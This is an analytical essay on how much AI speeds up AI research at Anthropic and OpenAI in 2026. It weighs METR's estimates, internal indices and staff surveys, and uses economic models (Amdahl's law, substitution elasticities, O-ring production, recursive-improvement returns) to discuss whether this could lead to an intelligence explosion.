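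Anthropic's broadest measure is its R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, Claude does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

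To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Having a Claude model rate Claude's work is an obvious weakness. The cut-off between levels also makes the rise look sharper than it may have been, much as exact-match scoring does. Because most of the work was at AL3, a modest improvement could move many tasks to the next level within months. The index also doesn't measure how much faster tasks get done when Claude leads them.

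| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier value | Later value | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of training code | 3 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) | A timer and fixed checks |
| Merged lines written by Claude | a few percent (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) | Attribution software |
| Lines merged per engineer per day | 1 (2024) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) | A line count |
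| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | A Claude model |
| R&D work that Claude leads | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Claude models |

### Estimates of the overall pace

In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A later card, for the smaller Haiku 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.7 times.

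The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

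Their main measurement uses Anthropic's internal version of the capability index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR's "about twice" and the system card's "no doubling attributable to AI" can be reconciled. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7, which is less than a doubling. Researchers were already using AI tools during the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, so a comparison with a laboratory that had no AI would give a larger number.

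Anthropic had made the same distinction in its August risk report, where it told the public that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The errors are too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so Anthropic's wording of the result mattered a lot. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public version understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from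 Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a road map. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

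When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Part of the gap could also come from Anthropic catching up, since a company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while by adopting ideas that already work elsewhere. On Epoch AI's public index, Anthropic's best score rose by about 11 points a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, then by about 23 a year up to Claude Fable 5. But Opus 4.5 had only drawn level with GPT-5, which was three months older, while Fable 5 set a record.

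### What researchers say about their own speed

Staff estimates are much higher than any of these. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times. By October, informal Slack polls at the company put the figure at around 12 times for its most capable internal model, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

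METR treats the Slack polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, among other things.

Technical workers in a broader survey by METR (2026) gave lower estimates. They thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects they were thinking of its past findings that how much faster people feel with AI differs from how much faster they are.

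### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by the company's own measurements, it had met this goal. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The supporting evidence comes from real sessions with OpenAI's researchers. An AI classifier sorted tasks by how long a person would need for them and judged whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, which could be anything from a one-line correction to a complete change of plan. This is consistent with the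 claim, because the definition allows for human direction. OpenAI found that the need for steering grows with complexity, so longer tasks probably need more help.

Until June 2026, OpenAI's research agents ran for less total time than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Running time measures effort rather than results, since an agent can spend many hours on a bad idea. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to grow more slowly than such figures.

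The company also classified what the agents wrote, using Epoch AI's division of research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category of work grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. This is not a good measure of planning, because a decision about next month's research might take one paragraph while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. Planning would look small even if agents did all of it. The evidence that agents have taken over troubleshooting is better. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

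### Open questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the models could not have remembered the answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same. Two papers are a tiny sample, and people who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to satisfy, but engineering was evidently not the obstacle.

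Anthropic had reported a success in April on a task that sounds just as open. Its agents investigated whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is 0% if the strong model ends up no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, and the computing cost about $18,000. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

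The agents in Anthropic's study could measure after each experiment whether they were getting closer to their goal, while those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to produce something that experts would accept as an answer. This may be a more useful division than the one between engineering and ideas, because Anthropic's agents had plenty of workable ideas. They did well when they could use a reliable score to separate the good ideas from the bad. Reasoning models also gained most on tasks with such a score, and Claude found its attacks on ciphers under the same condition.

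A test of smaller decisions had a similar result. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher took an unhelpful direction before recovering. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

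With 129 cases, each percentage has a standard error of about four points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The test also compares Claude with human decisions that Anthropic picked because they turned out badly. On 127 other moments, where the researcher chose well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, it would choose better than the researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions were mistakes.

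### Which parts lag, and whether they move together

| Part of research | Change by 2026 | What limits it now |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged lines | People have to review it |
| Improving a fixed experiment | 3-fold to 52-fold on Anthropic's test | Little, within the test |
| Troubleshooting | Fewer OpenAI researchers seek help from colleagues | Harder tasks still need steering |
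| Choosing the next step | 51% to 64% against poor human choices | About 20% against good ones |
| Choosing the question | No comparable scores over time | People still do it |
| Judging what a result is worth | No comparable scores over time | Experts rejected both results in the Kirgis study |
| Running experiments | A record number per researcher at OpenAI | Computing power |

Coding improved first, followed by experiments with a fixed goal. Judgement about the next step has begun to improve, but more slowly. In the log-odds used earlier for benchmark scores, Claude's success on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 2.2 in six months, while its score for choosing the next step rose by about 0.5 in five months. The two tests differ too much for the ratio to mean much, but coding and judgement clearly improved at different rates.

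Nobody has published a series of scores for choosing questions or judging results, so there is no direct evidence on whether the two skills improve together. The training that produced reasoning models needs a quick and reliable way to tell success from failure, and neither skill has one. A good way to reward sound judgement might therefore improve both at once, as checkable answers did for mathematics and programming in 2024. I expect judging results to improve first, because another experiment can often confirm or refute a result within days, while it may take months to learn whether a choice of research direction was right.

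Computing power also limits AI research, because experiments need chips. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since the company's records began in January 2025, but its supply of computing power had also grown a lot. Better judgement in a model would not add chips, although it could free the chips now used for pointless experiments.

Anthropic gives two reasons to think that weak judgement will not hold back progress for long. The first is that "research taste" may be just another ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. That's possible, but we don't know when it would happen. The second is that big ideas come years apart and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. Gundlach and colleagues found that two changes brought most of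 the measured gains in training efficiency, which counts against the second reason. But both changes needed years of ordinary engineering and much larger computers to produce those gains, and better agents would speed up at least the engineering.

### Delayed effects and poor measurements

Software outside the AI companies shows a similar gap between activity and results. In a study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. This suggests that writing code was never the main constraint on finishing a product.

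But the results may not have appeared yet. A team that writes code faster still has to test it and persuade users to try it. Downloads are also a poor measure of value. People don't have more time for new programs just because more exist, and a better version of an old program may not increase downloads.

Gains in AI research may well show up late too, because a better method affects scores only after someone has trained a model with it. METR's figure of 1.9 includes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. The 1.7 in the Haiku card dates from before METR added new internal models. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and that its rate didn't otherwise change. Organizations also take time to adjust. As Claude produced more code, human review became a bottleneck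 at Anthropic, and the company responded with an automated reviewer. Anthropic estimates that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website.

If delay explains most of the gap, the overall pace should keep rising for some time even without better models. If the lagging parts of research explain it, the pace should level off until judgement improves or computing power grows faster. The estimates of at least 1.5, then 1.7, then 1.9 seem to support the first explanation, but they cover different sets of models and all fit inside METR's confidence interval, so they don't establish a trend. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

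Poor measurement could also mean the overall gain is smaller than it looks. Infobae lists METR's reasons for caution, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most. A laboratory could have doubled its pace on such tasks while improving much less at research that nobody knows how to score. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

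A cleaner answer would need a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI. The Decoder reports that METR thinks this would be extremely informative, but it is hard to organize. The experiment would also have to run for months to measure the value of choosing better questions, and few researchers at a leading laboratory would agree to give up their AI agents for that long.

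## How gains on parts of AI research combine into overall speed

Anthropic's speed-up on its test of training code rose from 3-fold to 52-fold, but on most estimates its overall pace of research no more than doubled, because other parts of the work still took as long as before. Three simple models differ in how much of a local gain carries over to the total.

### Tasks done one after another

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, covers a fixed list of tasks that someone has to finish in sequence. If a share f of the original time goes to tasks that become s times as fast, the whole list speeds up by a factor of

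1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The term 1 − f is the time the unchanged tasks still take, and f/s is what remains of the others.

| Share of the work sped up (f) | s = 3 | s = 52 | s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 2.9 | 34 | 91 |
| 1 | 3 | 52 | 1,000 |

At f = 0.8, increasing the speedup on the automated tasks 17-fold, from 3x to 52x, raises the overall speedup only from 2.1x to 4.6x. Making those tasks instantaneous would raise it to 5x.

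The last tasks to be automated matter far more than the earlier ones. With s = 1,000, automating the final 1% of the original work makes research as a whole 11 times as fast. A laboratory that automated one more percentage point of the work each month would take more than four years to double its speed, and would make most of its total gain in the final month.

That abrupt finish depends on the last tasks being as easy to automate as the earlier ones. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models a whole economy in which automation depends on data. Even when that economy ends up fully automated, the share of tasks that people perform shrinks only as a power of time. If that share halved each time the elapsed time doubled, the ceiling in Amdahl's law, 1/(1 − f), would rise linearly, with no abrupt finish.

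Amdahl's law also means that very different gains on parts of the work can produce the same overall speedup. Anthropic's estimate of 1.7 fits a laboratory where 42% of the work goes 52 times as fast, or one where 90% of the work goes 1.8 times as fast. The first laboratory has almost reached its ceiling of 1.72, and could get much faster only by automating more kinds of work. The second has a ceiling of 10, so better tools for the same tasks could still speed it up a lot.

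The formula assumes that people move to whatever work is left. Suppose 80 of a laboratory's 100 staff write code and 20 judge results. If the programmers can't judge results, the laboratory finishes projects no faster than before, however quickly the code gets written.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the same arithmetic to the efficiency of AI algorithms. Suppose training needs two processes and AI helps to improve only one of them. Since their computing costs add up, overall efficiency A follows

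1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two processes start out equally efficient, a 1% gain in the second raises overall efficiency by about 0.5%. Once the second has become 52 times as efficient, another 1% gain adds only about 0.02%. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress is fast at first and then stalls unless AI also improves the other process. A natural ceiling can also end a spurt. If a program already runs at half of the highest possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double.

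### Inputs that partly replace each other

In Amdahl's law, extra output from one task can't make up for a shortage in another. Real laboratories have some room for this. Researchers who are short of chips can think harder about which experiments to run, and those who are short of good ideas can test more mediocre ones. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function. For research labour L and computing power K, it gives research output as

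R = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing power and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more computing power per researcher. When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of either input puts a ceiling on output. When it is above 1, there is no ceiling. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).)

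Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and AI then multiplies research labour while computing power stays fixed:

| Research labour | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 2,550 |

At σ = 0.5 this formula reduces to Amdahl's law with f = 0.5, so 10,000 times the labour only doubles output. At σ = 2 the same increase in labour multiplies output by more than 2,000. Forecasts of what automated researchers could achieve therefore depend heavily on σ.

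Nobody knows the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they measured how far the companies shifted towards it. Their basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make the two inputs good substitutes.

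Their other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the leading models, so the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

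The data aren't good enough to show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power. If the true fraction was different but constant, their estimates would not change. But a fixed fraction means that the number of frontier experiments never varies in their data, which makes it hard to learn how companies substitute between experiments and people. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the fraction changed over time.

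Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the same kind of function to research tasks. People do the tasks that AI can't, and AI does most or all of the rest. His main value for σ is 0.61, which he takes from an economic model of automation by Epoch AI, with a range from 0 to 0.83. If AI can perform a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing power to run on, research output reaches at most

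(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human staff would produce alone. At σ = 0 this is the ceiling from Amdahl's law, which is 5 when AI can do 80% of the tasks. At σ = 0.61 the ceiling is about 62, because abundant work on the automated tasks can partly make up for scarce work on the others. To get about halfway there, a laboratory would need AI labour equal to 100 times its human staff.

The difference between 5 and 62 comes entirely from an elasticity that nobody has measured inside an AI laboratory. Tadepalli also counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers and leaves out what experiments and training need, so his model does not include the shortage that worries Whitfill and Wu.

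### Projects that need every step to work

Research also involves steps where a mistake ruins everything after it. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model of such work, named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by aleximas, applies Kremer's idea to jobs in which every task must succeed for the result to be acceptable.

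In this model, the qualities of the steps multiply. Suppose a project has ten steps, and the weakest succeeds 20% of the time. If the other nine each succeed half the time, raising the weak step to 90% adds about 0.1 percentage points to the project's chance of success. If the other nine each succeed 99% of the time, the same improvement adds 64 points, raising the chance from 18% to 82%. An improvement in judging results could therefore have made almost no difference to an AI research agent a few years ago, but could make a very large difference once the agent is reliable at everything else.

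*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows that companies in such a setting may automate in discrete steps even when the machines improve smoothly. Automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so a company can profit from automating several at once. Workers also spend the time they save on their remaining tasks and do them better, so a machine has to be better to replace them.

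Handing work back and forth between AI and people can have a similar effect. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps in which AI can run neighbouring steps as one chain. They too find that productivity responds non-linearly to better AI. Suppose, for example, that AI does eight of nine steps, a person spends an hour on the fifth, and someone spends another hour reviewing each unbroken chain of AI steps. If AI learns the fifth step, the two chains merge and the human time needed falls from three hours to one hour of review.

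Checking and retrying make the O-ring model much less severe. If each of ten steps succeeds half the time and nobody can tell whether a project has worked until the end, success takes 1,024 attempts on average, or 10,240 steps. If the agent can reliably test each step, it can repeat only the ones that fail and needs about 20 steps in total. The attack on SIKE succeeded for the same reason, since Castryck and Decru could test each guess before making the next.

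The benefit of retrying depends on how good the test is. If the test accepts all correct work but also a tenth of wrong results, each accepted step is right 91% of the time, and all ten are right only 39% of the time, however often the agent retries. If the test accepts only 1% of wrong results, the chance that all ten are right rises to about 91%. Improving the test can therefore help the project more than improving the agent. Retrying also achieves little when the agent fails for the same reason every time, and it is impractical when each attempt takes months of training.

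### Can faster research speed itself up?

These models describe how much a given set of tools speeds up research. But faster AI research produces better tools, which could speed it up again. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines whether this feedback could drive ever faster progress with a fixed stock of chips. The analysis starts by assuming AI that can do every task in AI research.

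In Forethought's toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The same chips can then run two researchers. Each further doubling takes more papers, because people and machines find the easy improvements first. What happens next depends on how quickly that number grows:

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if the number triples | Months | Papers needed if it grows by half | Months |
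|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Progress slows down if each doubling of software efficiency takes more than twice as many papers as the last, and speeds up if it takes fewer. Forethought measures this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. The central estimate is 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. Forethought concludes that, in its model, full automation would more likely than not lead to acceleration. However, most of these estimates measure the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one.

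Even if the return, r, is below 1, software could improve rapidly for a while. If r is 0.7 and software first doubles in a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold within the first year.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback is strong enough today, before full automation. On their figures, doubling research effort roughly doubles algorithmic efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The process can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again, which means each point must raise effort by about 15%.

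Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% a point. Anthropic's research staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from when coding agents were new. That is a fourfold gain over 16 points, whereas 15% a point would have required more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff estimate is probably too high, and a twofold gain would mean only 4.4% a point.

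This is fairly good evidence that AI progress did not sustain its own acceleration over that period. It is weaker evidence about the latest models, because it averages over a year in which agents became much more useful. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising. They also warn that an acceleration could stay narrow, with AI improving rapidly at optimizing algorithms and passing benchmarks but not at the wider range of work that matters to the economy.

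Tadepalli extrapolates recent trends as automation continues and finds that acceleration lasts only if AI keeps taking over new research tasks and keeps getting cheaper to run. If AI stops taking over new tasks, the work left to people limits overall speed. Running costs also have to fall because a fixed stock of chips must cover more and more tasks, which otherwise leaves less computing power for each.

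The return on new tasks is 3.45 in his main calculation, well above the required 1. But the return on efficiency is only 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, though he says this is not the probability that the acceleration will happen. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

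### Limits from computing power and time

The main objection is that research requires experiments that need chips. Whitfill and Wu show that if computing power and labour are poor substitutes for each other, AI systems doing research can cause an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. They consider this condition implausible because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

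Better algorithms may not solve the problem, because they reduce the cost of training a leading model as well as the cost of an experiment. If useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models, a laboratory can afford no more of them than before. Researchers could avoid this limit by learning more from small experiments, which they already do to some extent.

Some algorithms also need more computing power before they help, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which better algorithms stop helping altogether once they advance beyond what the available computing power can support. But researchers may have found so many algorithms of this kind because they expected computing power to keep growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they would look for different ones.

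Training time is a separate constraint. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that a leading model can take three months or more to train. Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms could shorten the training. This is true, but a laboratory that uses a twofold gain in efficiency to halve a training run gets the same model sooner, not a better one. Improving an existing model with further training avoids some of the delay, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

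### A jump and an acceleration

None of these feedback models needs a jump in capability. Forethought says explicitly that its argument assumes only ordinary improvements that feed back into research. Chan and colleagues give a numerical example of how quickly such improvements could add up after full automation. They start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, about the recent rate, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before:

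| Doubling | Months it takes | Total months elapsed | The same progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 months |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 13.5 months |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.0 | 22.5 months |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.0 | 31.5 months |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 40.5 months |

By the end, progress is about ten times as fast as at the start. But software is only about two years ahead of the old trend, far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. Someone who measured it every month would see a curve getting steeper. Someone who measured it every two years would see what looked like a jump. (Taken literally, the formula leads to infinite progress by the nineteenth month, so some other limit has to stop it before then.)

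The example also assumes that the return r stays at about 1.4, the average for three fields of AI research. The 90% ranges for two of those fields include values well below 1, which would make progress slow down.

A jump in research speed is different from a jump in capability. If a laboratory automated its last research task tomorrow, its research could become several times faster overnight. Its best model would be no better that day, but the next ones would arrive sooner. On a chart of capability over time, the line would become steeper from that point without jumping.

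The size of such a bend is hard to estimate. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI matched human experts at today's running costs, OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. Forethought's rough guess is that efficiency would then double every month or two instead of every six months, which is only three to six times as fast despite the added workforce. Part of that speedup would come before AI matched experts, as it took over one task after another.

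The distinction matters for safety because an acceleration gives some warning, while a jump in capability might give none. In Chan and colleagues' example, the second and third doublings of efficiency are noticeably shorter than the first, and the third ends about six months before the pace has risen tenfold. But the warning is useful only if people act on it early, because by the ninth doubling, efficiency would double at least twice during a month-long safety test.

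### When research skill would behave like one problem

AI research could fall suddenly, as SIKE did, only if a single advance affected most of the work. This could happen if the same missing ability holds AI back on most of the remaining tasks. Suppose AI speeds up half of the research 52-fold, and most of the other half depends on judging whether a result is right. If a new model learns to judge results well, and AI can then speed up 95% of the work 52-fold, Amdahl's law implies that overall speed would rise from about 2 times to about 15 times the original in a single release. If the other half depended on ten unrelated abilities, the same rise would probably take many releases.

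Researchers could test for a shared limit by supplying the missing ability from outside and counting how many other tasks the agent can then do. The closest thing to such a test so far is a comparison of two studies. Agents succeeded in Anthropic's study of weak supervisors, where people supplied a reliable score, but not in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where people did not supply one. The comparison suggests that poor judgement of results holds back much other research work. The evidence is weak because the projects differed in many other ways and people chose the question in both.

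The other possibility is an algorithmic discovery that improves every later model, as the transformer and the training of reasoning models did. It would help with many research tasks at once because the same model does them all. But it would take effect only after the next round of training, and its full value might take years to appear, as the transformer's did.

How much a discovery of this kind speeds up research depends on how much of the work AI can already do. In Amdahl's law, a new ability raises f, while a cheaper or faster model raises s. If s rises tenfold, from 52 to 520, overall speed increases by only 7% when AI does 80% of the work and people do the rest. It increases 2.4-fold when AI does 99%, and tenfold when AI does everything and neither chips nor training time limits progress.
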